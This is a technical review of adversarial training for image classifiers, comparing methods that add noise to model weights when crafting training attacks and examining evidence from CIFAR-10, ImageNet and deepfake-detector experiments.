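# Randomising model weights when crafting adversarial inputs for training: methods and evidence

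## Adversarial training and the four places where weight noise can enter

Adversarial training makes a neural network harder to fool. In ordinary training, an optimiser uses labelled photographs to adjust an image classifier's weights, the millions of numbers that determine how it labels an image. In adversarial training, an algorithm first alters each photograph slightly, searching for the change that most increases the classifier's error. The optimiser then adjusts the weights using the altered photographs. The method became practical in 2014 and has held up better than most other defences.

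Since about 2018, researchers have tried disturbing a network's weights at some point in adversarial training, often by adding random numbers, in the hope that the finished network will resist attack better. Adv-BNN, Parametric Noise Injection, Adversarial Weight Perturbation, Randomized Adversarial Training, S2O and CTRW all do this in some form. The evidence comes almost entirely from small image classifiers, and it is hard to interpret because the methods put the noise in different places and the tests differ widely in strength.

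### Adversarial examples and the limit ε

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly, within a set limit, so that a network misclassifies it. Without the limit, an attacker could simply replace a picture of a cat with one of a dog. The usual limit, written ε, caps the change to each colour value. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 32×32-pixel colour images in ten classes, researchers nearly always set ε to 8/255, which means the attacker may move each colour value, a whole number from 0 to 255, up or down by at most 8. If δ is the change to the whole image, the rule is $\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon$.

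On RobustBench, a public leaderboard for robust image classifiers, a network with ordinary training correctly labels 94.78% of unaltered CIFAR-10 test images but 0.0% of images attacked in this way.

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, traced the weakness to the fact that networks respond almost linearly to their inputs. In a purely linear model with weights $w$, adding a change $\eta$ to the input shifts the output by $w^\top\eta$. If each input value can change by at most $\epsilon$, the largest shift comes from $\eta = \epsilon\,\mathrm{sign}(w)$. With $n$ input values and an average weight size of $m$, that shift is $\epsilon m n$. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so with $\epsilon = 8/255$ the output shifts by about $96m$, although no single value changes much.

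Random changes have a much smaller effect. If a coin flip decides whether each value goes up or down by ε, the contributions mostly cancel, and (for weights of similar size) the typical shift grows with $\sqrt{n}$ instead of $n$. On CIFAR-10, that makes the shift about 55 times smaller. Goodfellow and colleagues tested random noise in training on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Adversarial training cut a network's error on adversarial examples from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random input noise of the same maximum size left the error almost unchanged, at 86.2% or 90.4% depending on the kind of noise. Weight noise differs from input noise, but this result is a reason to want good evidence that weight noise helps.

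### One attack step and one update step

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put adversarial training into the form that nearly everyone now uses, a minimum over weights of a maximum over inputs:

$$\min_\theta \; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)\Big]$$

Here θ stands for the weights, $x$ for an image, $y$ for its correct label, and $L$ for the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct label a low probability. The inner maximum is the attack step, which searches for the permitted change to the image that raises the loss most while the weights stay fixed. The outer minimum is the update step, which holds the altered image fixed and changes the weights to lower the loss on it.

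Nobody can compute the inner maximum exactly for a deep network. The standard approximation is projected gradient descent (PGD), which repeats one small move:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \mathrm{clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_t + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}\,\nabla_{\delta} L(\theta,\, x+\delta_t,\, y)\big)$$

On CIFAR-10, Mądry and colleagues trained with an attack that takes seven steps of size 2 and changes each colour value by at most 8, in units of 1/255. For example, if a value starts at 120, the attack first adds a random offset within the limit, such as +5, which makes it 125. Backpropagation then gives the gradient of the loss with respect to this value. If the gradient is positive, increasing the value raises the loss, so the attack adds 2 and the offset becomes +7. If the gradient is positive again, the next step would take the offset to +9, so the attack clips it to +8. Each of the seven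 steps updates all 3,072 values in the image at once.

Then comes the update. The optimiser computes the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, at the attacked image, and takes a small step against it, with learning rate $\eta$ (from here on the symbol has this meaning):

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\nabla_\theta L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

The next batch of images needs a new attack, computed against the new weights. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) calculate that a training iteration with a ten-step attack takes about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

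The worst δ depends on θ, yet the update treats δ as a constant. Danskin's theorem justifies this because, for a smooth loss, the gradient taken at the worst input gives a valid direction for lowering the worst-case loss. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged that real networks violate the theorem's conditions, since their loss has kinks and PGD finds only approximate maxima, but in their runs the loss on attacked images still fell steadily. The theorem also requires δ to be the worst input for the same weights at which the optimiser takes the gradient, so adding noise to the weights for only one of these two steps removes the guarantee.

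A widespread variant splits the objective in two. Zhang, Xing and colleagues (2019), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off between Robustness and Accuracy*, showed that a classifier's error under attack is the sum of its ordinary error and a "boundary error", the share of inputs that it classifies correctly but that lie within ε of being classified otherwise. Their method, TRADES, has one term for each:

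$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}\Big[L(\theta, x, y) + \beta \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} D\big(f(\theta,x),\, f(\theta,x+\delta)\big)\Big]$$

The function $f$ is the network's output and $D$ measures the difference between two outputs. The attack in TRADES therefore searches for the input whose output differs most from the output on the clean image, regardless of the label. The factor β controls the trade-off between accuracy on clean images and accuracy under attack. When Zhang and colleagues raised it from 0.1 to 5 on a small CIFAR-10 network, accuracy under attack rose from 26.53% to 50.64% while accuracy on clean images fell from 91.31% to 81.72%.

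### Measuring robustness

The field's two basic measurements are clean accuracy, the share of unaltered test images that the network classifies correctly, and robust accuracy, the share that it still classifies correctly under a named attack. The attack must be named because a weak one makes the network look more robust than it is. The TRADES network that scored 56.61% against a 20-step PGD attack in its own paper scores 53.08% on RobustBench. The difference can be much larger. *Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) reports 51.31% under 50-step PGD and 42.43% under AutoAttack for one single-step training method.

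The RobustBench figures come from AutoAttack. Croce and Hein (2020) introduced it in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* after finding two common reasons plain PGD fails. Its step size is fixed, so the loss often stalls at a mediocre value. And when a network is extremely confident in the right label, the gradient of the usual loss rounds to zero, so PGD has no direction to follow. AutoAttack combines two versions of PGD that adjust their own step size and use different loss functions, a third attack (FAB) that searches for the smallest change that flips the label, and a fourth (Square Attack) that uses no gradients. An image counts as safe only if all four attacks fail. Croce and Hein tested more than 50 published models with AutoAttack. For all but two, they measured lower robust accuracy than the original papers had reported,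 and for 13 the drop exceeded ten points.

Zero gradients are one instance of gradient masking, in which a network's gradients mislead an attack and make the network look more robust than it is. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a single conference, found that seven relied on this effect, and broke six of them completely and the seventh in part. They also listed symptoms of the problem: a one-step attack beats a many-step attack, an attacker without access to the gradients does better than one with access, random search finds adversarial examples that gradient methods miss, or a larger ε does not make attacks succeed more often.

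Randomness produces the effect almost automatically. Suppose a network draws new noise on its weights each time it classifies an image. An attacker who computes one gradient gets the gradient for one draw, and the network answers with another. The remedy is to average over many draws:

$$\nabla_x\, \mathbb{E}_\nu\big[L(\theta+\nu,\, x,\, y)\big] \approx \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} \nabla_x L(\theta+\nu_k,\, x,\, y)$$

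The averaged-gradient attack, which the literature calls expectation over transformation, assumes that the attacker knows the distribution of the noise but cannot predict the particular draw. A robustness figure for a randomised network is unreliable unless the attack averaged over enough draws. Readers cannot check such figures against the RobustBench leaderboard, because it does not admit networks with random elements.

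### How robust CIFAR-10 networks are now

As of April 2026, the largest network of Bartoldson and colleagues leads RobustBench for CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still lists it first. MeanSparse, which modifies the same network after training, reaches 75.28% under AutoAttack, and Bunzel (2026), in *VanillaBench*, calls it the most robust model on that basis. But an attack adapted to MeanSparse lowers its robust accuracy to 73.10%, and RobustBench ranks it second.

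What is striking about the leader is how conventional its training is. The recipe is ten steps of PGD, the TRADES loss from 2019 and a running average of the weights, with no mention of weight noise. The gains came from elsewhere. Bartoldson and colleagues trained on 300 million synthetic images from image generators, mixed with the real ones, and spent more than $10^{21}$ arithmetic operations. Before that they trained hundreds of smaller runs to learn how the loss depends on the number of weights $N$ and the number of training images $D$:

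$$\text{loss} \approx \frac{A}{N^{a}} + \frac{B}{D^{b}} + E$$

The constants $B$ and $E$ depend on how realistic the synthetic images are. According to the fit, the previous leading model used too large a network and too little data. With the same computing budget, a network of 79 million weights reached 71.59%, compared with 70.69% for the earlier network of 267 million. The remaining two points came from a larger computing budget.

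The same formula puts the accuracy ceiling near 90%, because $E$ does not vanish at any scale. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 attacked test images that had fooled their network. Average human accuracy was 90.46%, assuming that people would classify all the other images correctly. The team judged 727 of the 2,629 images invalid because the attack had left no recognisable picture of the labelled object. Three people are a small sample, but the agreement between the two estimates suggests that the highest achievable accuracy is below 100%.

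RobustBench results for WideResNet-34-10, a mid-sized network used in much of the literature, help show how much a gain of one or two points is worth. Without extra or synthetic images, they include 44.04% for the method of Mądry and colleagues, 53.08% for TRADES, 56.17% for Adversarial Weight Perturbation and 58.04% for the best entry, from 2022. Two points are a respectable share of the five that separate TRADES from the best entry, but they are small beside the nearly sixteen between that entry and the overall leader, most of which come from data, network size and compute. Changing the attack can also shift the result by more than two points. With 10,000 test images and a robust accuracy around 55%, sampling error alone is about half a point, before any variation between training runs.

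Comparisons should also include clean accuracy, because a method that gains a point of robustness may only have given up clean accuracy for it, a trade-off that β controls in TRADES. Across the 98 CIFAR-10 entries at 8/255 that Bunzel compiled, mean robust accuracy is 53.44%, and clean accuracy averages 7.59 points below that of ordinarily trained networks of the same or a similar design.

### Robust overfitting and flatness

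Most of the reasons to expect weight noise to help come from two further ideas. The first is robust overfitting, in which robust accuracy falls on test images while it is still rising on training images. It typically begins after the first cut in the learning rate, and can lower test robust accuracy by several percentage points by the end of a long run. Two papers can therefore report quite different figures for the same method if one uses the best network from training and the other uses the last.

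Flatness is how little the loss changes when the weights move slightly. Write $\rho(\theta)$ for the worst-case loss that adversarial training minimises, the whole bracketed expectation in the formula of Mądry and colleagues. One can then measure the lack of flatness on average or at worst:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\nu}\big[\rho(\theta+\nu)\big] - \rho(\theta) \qquad\text{or}\qquad \max_{\|v\|\le\gamma}\rho(\theta+v) - \rho(\theta)$$

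The average version of flatness uses random weight noise ν, usually Gaussian, while the worst-case version uses the most harmful weight perturbation $v$ of size at most γ. The conjecture is that flat solutions carry over better from training images to test images, because the test loss is a slightly shifted version of the training loss, and a small shift changes the loss little where it is flat. However, measured flatness depends on how the weights are scaled. In many networks, multiplying one layer's weights by ten and dividing the next layer's by ten leaves every output unchanged but alters how much the same noise disturbs the network. Any comparison of noise levels therefore has to account for the size of the weights.

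### The four places

The survey *Adversarial Training* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses separate symbols for the weights of the network under attack and the weights of the network in training. In standard adversarial training, the two are equal. Weight noise can make them differ, and separating them gives a clear way to sort the methods.

Let $A(\theta)$ be the change δ that PGD finds when it attacks a network with weights θ. Let ν and ν′ be independent draws of noise, and let $g$ be the gradient that the optimiser uses, so the update is always $\theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta g$. The noise affects where the optimiser computes the gradient but does not stay in the stored weights.

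| Where the noise enters | Attack step | Update step | Prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere (standard) | $\delta = A(\theta)$ | $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ | $f(\theta, x)$ |
| Attack step only | $\delta = A(\theta+\nu)$ | $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta, x+\delta, y)$ | $f(\theta, x)$ |
| Update step only | $\delta = A(\theta)$ | $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta+\nu, x+\delta, y)$ | $f(\theta, x)$ |
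| Both, same draw | $\delta = A(\theta+\nu)$ | $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta+\nu, x+\delta, y)$ | $f(\theta, x)$ |
| Both, fresh draw | $\delta = A(\theta+\nu)$ | $g = \nabla_\theta L(\theta+\nu', x+\delta, y)$ | $f(\theta, x)$ |
| Test time | any of the above | any of the above | $f(\theta+\nu, x)$ |

With noise in the attack step only, the network trains on images that would fool a slightly different network. If PGD found the true maximum, such images could never be harder for the current weights than the standard ones:

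$$L\big(\theta,\, x+A(\theta+\nu),\, y\big) \;\le\; \max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon} L(\theta,\, x+\delta,\, y)$$

Adding noise only in the update step leaves the attack at full strength. Over many steps, the optimiser averages the gradient across a small neighbourhood of θ, which favours weights whose neighbours also perform well on the same attacked images.

When both steps share a draw, each step is ordinary adversarial training of a noisy network, and Danskin's theorem applies to it as well as it ever does. Over many draws the procedure minimises $\mathbb{E}_\nu[\rho(\theta+\nu)]$. For small Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$ on every weight, and treating the loss as smooth, this is roughly

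$$\rho(\theta) + \frac{\sigma^2}{2}\,\mathrm{tr}\,\nabla^2\rho(\theta)$$

which is the usual objective plus a penalty on curvature. Sharing the draw thus amounts to asking for flatness in the average sense. A fresh draw for the update breaks the match, so that the optimiser averages over neighbouring weights but works with images computed for a different neighbour.

Noise at test time is a separate decision, since a network can train with noise and run without it, or the reverse. Only test-time noise makes the finished network random, so the averaged-gradient attack is necessary only then.

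The same layout accommodates a worst-case perturbation $v$ in place of ν. To isolate the effect of noise in the attack, an experiment must change only the attack column, comparing either attack-only noise with standard training or noise in both steps with noise in the update alone. If a method that perturbs the weights in both steps beats standard training, the improvement could come entirely from the perturbation in the update.

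### Why noise in the attack might help at all

On the face of it, adding noise to the weights while crafting the attack should not help. PGD already looks for the worst input for the current weights, and noise makes it look for the worst input for different weights. Noise is also unlikely to help by moving PGD out of poor local maxima. Mądry and colleagues restarted PGD from 100,000 random points around individual images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, with no outliers.

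They also tested the attack using weights from a different network. Seven-step PGD computed on their CIFAR-10 network itself left 50.0% accuracy, while the same attack computed on a copy trained independently from a different starting point left 64.2%. An independent copy differs from the original far more than a version with a little Gaussian noise does, so noise should weaken the attack less, but these figures give no reason to expect noise to strengthen it.

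So if attack noise helps, it must do so by some means other than producing harder examples. It might delay robust overfitting by making the changes to each image less predictable every time the network sees it. It might steer training towards flatter solutions, though the case for that is much more direct when the noise is in the update. Or the benefit might not be real, because a network that trains on weaker attacks can learn to mask its gradients, and a gain in robustness measured with plain PGD would then disappear under AutoAttack.

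## Attacking an altered copy of the network: a worked example and borrowed attacks

Noise in the attack step weakens the attack by an amount that depends on the size of the noise, and its effect on training depends on whether the update step uses the same random draw. A linear classifier is simple enough that we can work out both effects by hand.

### A classifier with three weights

This example uses invented numbers, chosen for easy arithmetic. The classifier has three inputs and weights $w = (1, 0.5, 0.1)$, and it outputs the sign of $w^\top x$. The correct label $y$ is +1 or −1, and the margin $y\,w^\top x$ is positive when the classifier is right. The attack changes each input by at most ε to reduce the margin.

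The exact attack is the sign rule of Goodfellow and colleagues turned against the correct label, $\delta_i = -\epsilon y\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i)$, which cuts the margin by

$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i| = (1 + 0.5 + 0.1)\,\epsilon = 1.6\,\epsilon$$

Now suppose the attack step uses $w+\nu$, where each $\nu_i$ is an independent Gaussian number with standard deviation $\sigma = 0.5$. The attack moves input $i$ in the direction given by the sign of $w_i+\nu_i$, but the classifier that receives the altered input still has weights $w$. With probability $\Phi(|w_i|/\sigma)$ the noisy sign is right and the move cuts the margin by $\epsilon|w_i|$. Otherwise the move goes the wrong way and raises the margin by the same amount. (Here $\Phi(z)$ is the probability that a standard Gaussian number falls below $z$.) The average cut is therefore

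$$\epsilon\sum_i |w_i|\big(2\Phi(|w_i|/\sigma)-1\big) = (0.954 + 0.341 + 0.016)\,\epsilon \approx 1.31\,\epsilon$$

The noise flips the sign of the largest weight 2% of the time, the middle one 16% and the smallest 42%, so the attack moves the third input in the right direction only slightly more often than chance. The attack's total effect falls by only 18% because one large weight dominates the sum. For a classifier with a hundred weights of 0.1, the exact attack would cut the margin by 10ε and the noisy one by about 1.6ε.

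If the attack and the loss share the same draw, the relevant margin is that of the noisy classifier. The attack now always has the right sign, and the cut is the average size of the noisy weights:

$$\epsilon\sum_i \mathbb{E}|w_i+\nu_i| = \epsilon\sum_i\Big[\sigma\sqrt{\tfrac{2}{\pi}}\,e^{-w_i^2/2\sigma^2} + |w_i|\big(2\Phi(|w_i|/\sigma)-1\big)\Big] \approx (1.008+0.583+0.407)\,\epsilon \approx 2.00\,\epsilon$$

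This is more than 1.6ε because noise makes small weights bigger on average. A weight of 0.1 grows to an average size of 0.41, which accounts for about three quarters of the increase. But the attack is stronger only against the noisy classifier. The same altered input cuts the original classifier's margin by 1.31ε.

With independent draws, ν for the attack and ν′ for the loss, the two factors in each term average separately:

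$$\mathbb{E}\big[(w_i+\nu'_i)\,\mathrm{sign}(w_i+\nu_i)\big] = w_i\big(2\Phi(w_i/\sigma)-1\big)$$

The second draw averages out, so the cut falls back to 1.31ε. By the same reasoning, noise in the loss alone leaves the cut at 1.6ε.

We can see what training would do in each case by using the simplest loss, the negative of the margin. The update step holds δ fixed and changes each weight in proportion to $y x_i + y\delta_i$. The first term gives informative inputs more weight. The second term equals $-\epsilon$ times the sign the attack used for that weight, so it usually pulls the weight towards zero.

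| Where the noise enters | Average cut in the margin | Average pull towards zero on the weights 1, 0.5 and 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 1.60ε | 1.00ε, 1.00ε, 1.00ε |
| Attack step only | 1.31ε | 0.95ε, 0.68ε, 0.16ε |
| Update step only | 1.60ε | 1.00ε, 1.00ε, 1.00ε |
| Both, same draw | 2.00ε | 0.95ε, 0.68ε, 0.16ε |
| Both, independent draws | 1.31ε | 0.95ε, 0.68ε, 0.16ε |

Training against the exact attack pulls every weight toward zero equally. A weight stays nonzero only if its input carries enough evidence to outweigh ε, so the classifier learns to ignore inputs that an attacker could easily overwhelm. Adding noise to the attack largely removes this pull on small weights. A real attacker who knows the weights has no reason to add noise and can exploit every weight.

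The pull on the weights is the same with a shared draw as with independent draws, even though the attacks cut the margin by very different amounts. This is because the gradient of a linear function does not depend on the weights at which it is computed. The cases differ when the loss is curved. Under the usual logistic loss, images with lower margins have more influence on the update. Attack-only noise leaves the attacked margins larger than they would be under a real attack, so the updates shrink too early. A shared draw makes the margins smaller than under a real attack, so the classifier has to build up a larger margin to reach the same loss. Independent draws combine the weakened attack with random fluctuations in the margin, so the classifier learns some tolerance of weight noise but trains less against a strong attack.

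All of this assumes noise about as large as the weights. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the cut is 1.595ε for attack-only noise and 1.601ε for a shared draw, and both effects practically vanish.

### What the linear case leaves out

A linear classifier has the same gradient at every input, so one step finds the exact worst case and gradient masking cannot occur. The classifier in this example also has only three weights, too few to memorise a training set. In a deep network, the gradient changes with the input and there are enough weights to memorise a training set, so noise could still help in three ways.

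Randomising the weights may help an attack get around gradient masking, in which the network's own gradients mislead the attack during training. Gradients from an altered copy may point towards more harmful inputs. Noise cannot beat the true worst case, but a misled attack falls short of it, so noise could improve the attack.

Noise might also delay robust overfitting by varying the training attacks, or it might flatten the loss. The Adversarial Weight Perturbation experiments test flatness most directly.

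Researchers had already trained networks on attacks crafted against other networks, which is a close precedent for weight noise with respect to masking and variety. In the weight-noise notation, this replaces $A(\theta+\nu)$ with $A(\phi)$, where $\phi$ is the weights of a separately trained network.

### How far weak spots differ between networks

Borrowed attacks can work because adversarial examples transfer, meaning that an input computed to fool one network often fools another, though far from always. Katzir and Elovici (2021), in *Who's Afraid of Adversarial Transferability?*, trained 101 networks on CIFAR-10 with the same design, data and algorithm, changing only the random starting weights. They computed 10,000 adversarial examples on one network and tried them on the other 100. On average, an example fooled 36% of them, and in a similar experiment on MNIST, 8%.

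These rates are probably on the low side, because the attack stopped very close to the point where the first network's output changed, and such marginal examples transfer badly. The choice of source network also mattered. When Katzir and Elovici made matched examples on two source networks and excluded those that fooled no target, the outcomes agreed in only 27% of cases. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Protecting Neural Networks with Hierarchical Random Switching*, likewise found that networks with the same architecture but different starting weights had different vulnerable spots.

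In *LGV*, Gubri, Cordy and colleagues (2022) tested how adding Gaussian noise to a network's weights affects an attack. They attacked a ResNet-50, a standard image network with about 25.6 million weights, adding fresh noise of standard deviation 0.005 to every weight at each of 50 attack steps. When they tried the resulting images on eight other networks, the success rate was between 1.1 and 20.8 percentage points higher than for the same attack without noise. It rose from 45.3% to 60.6% against a separately trained ResNet-50, with changes of at most 4/255, but only from 5.3% to 6.6% against the quite different Inception v3.

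Two control experiments help to explain the gain. When Gubri and colleagues put plain Gaussian noise on the input gradient instead of the weights, success did not improve at any noise level. To first order, weight noise changes the gradient like this:

$$\nabla_x L(\theta+\nu, x, y) \approx \nabla_x L(\theta, x, y) + \big(\nabla_\theta\nabla_x L(\theta, x, y)\big)\,\nu$$

In the linear three-weight classifier, the last term is just independent noise on each input. In a deep network, the layers mix and shape this noise, so the gradient varies in ways that reflect the network's structure.

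In the other control, they used one random direction for the whole attack. None of the ten directions they tried raised the success rate, so the benefit came from using many nearby copies of the network during a single attack. This presumably stops the attack from relying on quirks of one exact set of weights. A training method that redraws the noise at every PGD step could therefore behave quite differently from one that draws it once per batch. Even with redrawing, only a narrow range of noise levels helped.

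The implications for training are less clear, because the experiment measured success against *other* networks, whereas the attack step in adversarial training targets the network being trained. Examples that fool many networks may be more useful than examples that exploit weaknesses specific to the network's current weights, but this needs to be tested in training experiments.

### Ensemble adversarial training

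In *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017) provided such evidence for attacks from separate networks. They were trying to fix a failure of low-compute adversarial training on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Earlier work had trained an Inception v3 network against an attack that takes a single gradient step towards the network's lowest-probability class. Training can lower the loss on such attacks by making the network robust, or by curving its loss surface near each image so that a single step no longer finds a harmful change.

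This network had largely done the latter. The one-step attack reached 19% of the loss of a strong many-step attack on an ordinary Inception v3, but only 7% on the adversarially trained version. The one-step attack computed on the trained network itself caused an error rate of 26.6%, whereas the same attack borrowed from an undefended Inception v4 caused 36.3%. Masking can therefore make an attack computed on a different network stronger than one computed on the network itself. When Tramèr and colleagues added a small random move before the gradient step, the trained network's error rate rose to 64.8%.

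They remedied this by taking some of the training attacks from networks that never change. For each batch, the algorithm randomly picks either the network in training or one of two or three fixed networks trained beforehand. It computes one-step attacks on the chosen network and replaces half the images in the batch with the results. The network in training can learn to weaken attacks computed on itself, but it cannot influence those computed on the fixed networks.

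Tramèr and colleagues tested the result with 20 attacks transferred from networks that were not used in training. They limited the changes to 16/256, about twice the usual CIFAR-10 limit. The table gives error rates in percent, so lower is better.

| Network | Source of training attacks | Unaltered images | One-step attack on itself | Worst transferred attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception v3 | Itself | 22.0 | 26.6 | 40.8 |
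| Inception v3 | Itself and two others | 23.6 | 30.0 | 34.0 |
| Inception v3 | Itself and three others | 24.2 | 43.3 | 33.4 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself | 19.8 | 21.4 | 34.5 |
| Inception ResNet v2 | Itself and two others | 20.2 | 26.0 | 27.0 |

Training on borrowed attacks clearly improved resistance to transferred attacks but slightly reduced accuracy on unaltered images. It also reduced masking. On Inception v3, the one-step attack's loss rose from 7% of the many-step attack's loss to 13% with two fixed networks and 18% with three.

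Tramèr and colleagues concluded that the benefit came mostly from separating the attack from the network being trained, not from using a variety of networks, because adding a third fixed network lowered the worst transferred error by only 0.6 points. That is reasonable, but the test of variety was weak. Adding one network to two is a small change, and it also reduced the share of attacks computed on the network in training from a third to a quarter. Variety sometimes mattered a good deal in their MNIST experiments, which compared one fixed network with three across four small designs. With three, the worst transferred error hardly changed for one design (6.6% to 6.5%), rose for another (6.8% to 8.8%) and fell for the other two (17.2% to 14.5%, and 38.6% to 29.8%). For the last design, training with one fixed network had been worse than ordinary adversarial training (32.5%).

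Weight noise separates the attack from the network being trained less completely than a fixed network does, because the noisy copy $\theta+\nu$ still changes with θ. Gradient masking would require gradients that are misleading across a whole neighbourhood of weights instead of at a single point. That may well be harder, but it is possible, unlike masking the gradients of a fixed network. Masking is also a bigger problem for one-step training than for PGD training, so noise may have less masking to correct in methods that use PGD.

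### Attacks on the ensemble-trained networks themselves

The improvements held only against attackers who did not have the weights. Tramèr and colleagues reported that many-step attacks, and one-step attacks with a random start, were about as effective against the ensemble-trained networks as against the network trained on its own attacks. Their Inception ResNet v2 still came first among 70 entries in the opening round of a 2017 competition on adversarial defences, where attackers had to rely on transfer.

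Kannan, Kurakin and Goodfellow (2018) later measured the weakness in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*. They ran attacks of up to ten steps with full access to the weights, aiming for specific wrong labels with perturbations of at most 16/255. A network trained with ensemble adversarial training kept 1.3% accuracy, against 0.7% for an undefended network. Training on many-step PGD attacks did only somewhat better, at 3.9%.

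Even the resistance to transferred attacks depended on which network the attacks were computed on. Kannan and colleagues computed attacks on a network they had trained with many-step adversarial training, and these cut the ensemble-trained network's accuracy from 66.6% to 47.1%. They suspected that earlier tests had been too easy because the transferred attacks came from networks with at most weak adversarial training. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) supports that suspicion with a wider benchmark, in which adversarially trained networks resisted attacks from ordinary networks but were fragile against attacks from one another.

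The defence that Kannan and colleagues proposed also failed under a later attack. It penalises differences between the network's outputs on clean and attacked images, and it had reached 27.9% accuracy in their full-access test. *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) reduced that to 0.1% at the same perturbation limit, using an attack that counts any wrong label as a success. This removes the defence's apparent advantage over ensemble adversarial training, but it does not improve the case for the latter, since a stronger attack could only lower its 1.3% accuracy.

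### Training on borrowed attacks alone

Ensemble adversarial training still computes some of its attacks on the network being trained. *PubDef* (Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues, 2023) uses none of these. It aims to protect networks whose weights stay secret against attackers who borrow attacks from publicly available networks. In most cases, its best or near-best recipe picks one of several fixed source networks at random for each training step and uses PGD attacks computed on it.

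On CIFAR-10, Sitawarin and colleagues trained a WideResNet-34-10 with four source networks. Its accuracy was 96.1% on unaltered images and 88.6% under the most successful of 264 transferred attacks, compared with 85.3% and 68.8% for the best adversarially trained network of the same design. But when they ran PGD on the defended network's own weights, its accuracy fell to 0%.

This is a clear warning about attack-only alteration. If the training attacks have no connection to the current weights, a network can become very good at resisting them and remain defenceless against an attack on itself. A slightly noisy copy is far from that extreme, but more noise moves training towards it, and testing only with transferred attacks would not reveal the damage.

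*PubDef* also offers a better test of variety among the sources. Its four sources were each trained differently: ordinarily, adversarially with a cap on the change to each colour value, adversarially with a cap on the overall size of the change, and against corruptions such as blur. Going from four sources to 24 raised accuracy under attack by only about 1%. Leaving out the source trained with the overall cap lowered it by 28.5%, and leaving out the corruption-trained one lowered it by 31.7%. Sitawarin and colleagues also found that attacks from each of the two adversarially trained groups resembled one another more than they resembled attacks from other groups.

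Resistance to transfer improved when the networks were of different kinds, but hardly depended on how many there were. Gaussian noise can generate an unlimited number of copies, but they are all variants of one network with one training history. These experiments measured only resistance to transfer, but if the same pattern holds for attacks on the network's own weights, noise supplies mostly the less useful sort of variety.

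### Surrogate attacks on deepfake detectors

Serrano, Umlil and Thomas (January 2026), in *Deepfake detectors are DUMB*, compared the two sources of training attacks on a different task, classifying face images as real or fake. They trained five detectors, and a fifth of each training set consisted of attacked images, with changes of at most 9/255. They made these images using either an undefended detector of the same design or several detectors of different designs, which the study calls surrogates. The attacks were PGD with four steps, a one-step attack, and FPBA, which also manipulates the frequency content of the image.

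Each pair in the table gives the percentage of attacked images that the detectors misclassified, first after training on attacks from the same design and then after training on surrogate attacks. Lower is better. "New data" means the test images came from a second collection of deepfakes.

| Training attack | Attacks from the same design | Attacks from other designs | Same design, new data | Other designs, new data |
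|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7 | 68.7 | 53.0 | 55.8 |
| PGD | 20.2 → 16.1 | 34.2 → 14.4 | 58.4 → 55.7 | 59.9 → 54.1 |
| One-step | 31.5 → 31.0 | 37.1 → 25.1 | 66.1 → 58.8 | 66.0 → 55.7 |
| FPBA | 28.6 → 32.2 | 44.3 → 25.9 | 47.5 → 49.5 | 51.7 → 48.9 |
| All three | 1.1 → 5.2 | 20.1 → 6.2 | 59.1 → 57.3 | 60.8 → 57.0 |

Surrogates helped a lot when the test attacks came from other designs and the data stayed the same. Against PGD, they more than halved the share of misclassified images. Results were mixed when the test attacks came from the same design, with surrogates doing worse against FPBA and the combination of all three attacks. On new data, surrogates usually helped a little, but several of the trained detectors did worse than detectors without any adversarial training. Ordinary error explains part of the poor results on new data. The measure counts every attacked image that a detector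 gets wrong, including images it would have misclassified anyway, and the undefended detectors were already much less accurate on the new data.

The large gains are also fairly simple to explain, because the test attacks came from the same five undefended detectors that supplied the surrogate attacks for training, though on different images. Tramèr and colleagues kept their test sources separate from their training sources.

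More importantly, nobody attacked the trained detectors directly. Serrano and colleagues label the same-design case "white box", but its test images were crafted to fool the undefended detector and then reused on the trained one. The low figures in that column are therefore weak evidence of how the trained detector would perform against an attacker who has its weights. The detailed results suggest that the detectors were learning to recognise particular attacks. After training on PGD examples from their own design, they misclassified at most 0.3% of PGD-attacked images, but between 7% and 43% of images altered by the one-step attack, which had been the weaker of the two against undefended detectors. A generally robust network should have misclassified fewer images from the weaker attack.

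## Bayesian networks attacked through sampled weights: Adv-BNN and its retest

A network trained only on attacks crafted against other networks can be defenceless against attacks computed from its own weights. In *Adv-BNN*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2018) attacked the network being trained, but redrew its weights at random before computing each gradient. They reported robust accuracy often more than ten points above that of ordinary adversarial training. A retest the next year, on one of their three datasets, found no such advantage.

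### Weights with a mean and a spread

An ordinary network stores one number for each weight. A Bayesian neural network stores two, a mean $\mu_j$ and a spread $\sigma_j$, and draws the weight afresh each time it processes an image:

$$w_j = \mu_j + \sigma_j z_j, \qquad z_j \sim \mathcal{N}(0,1)$$

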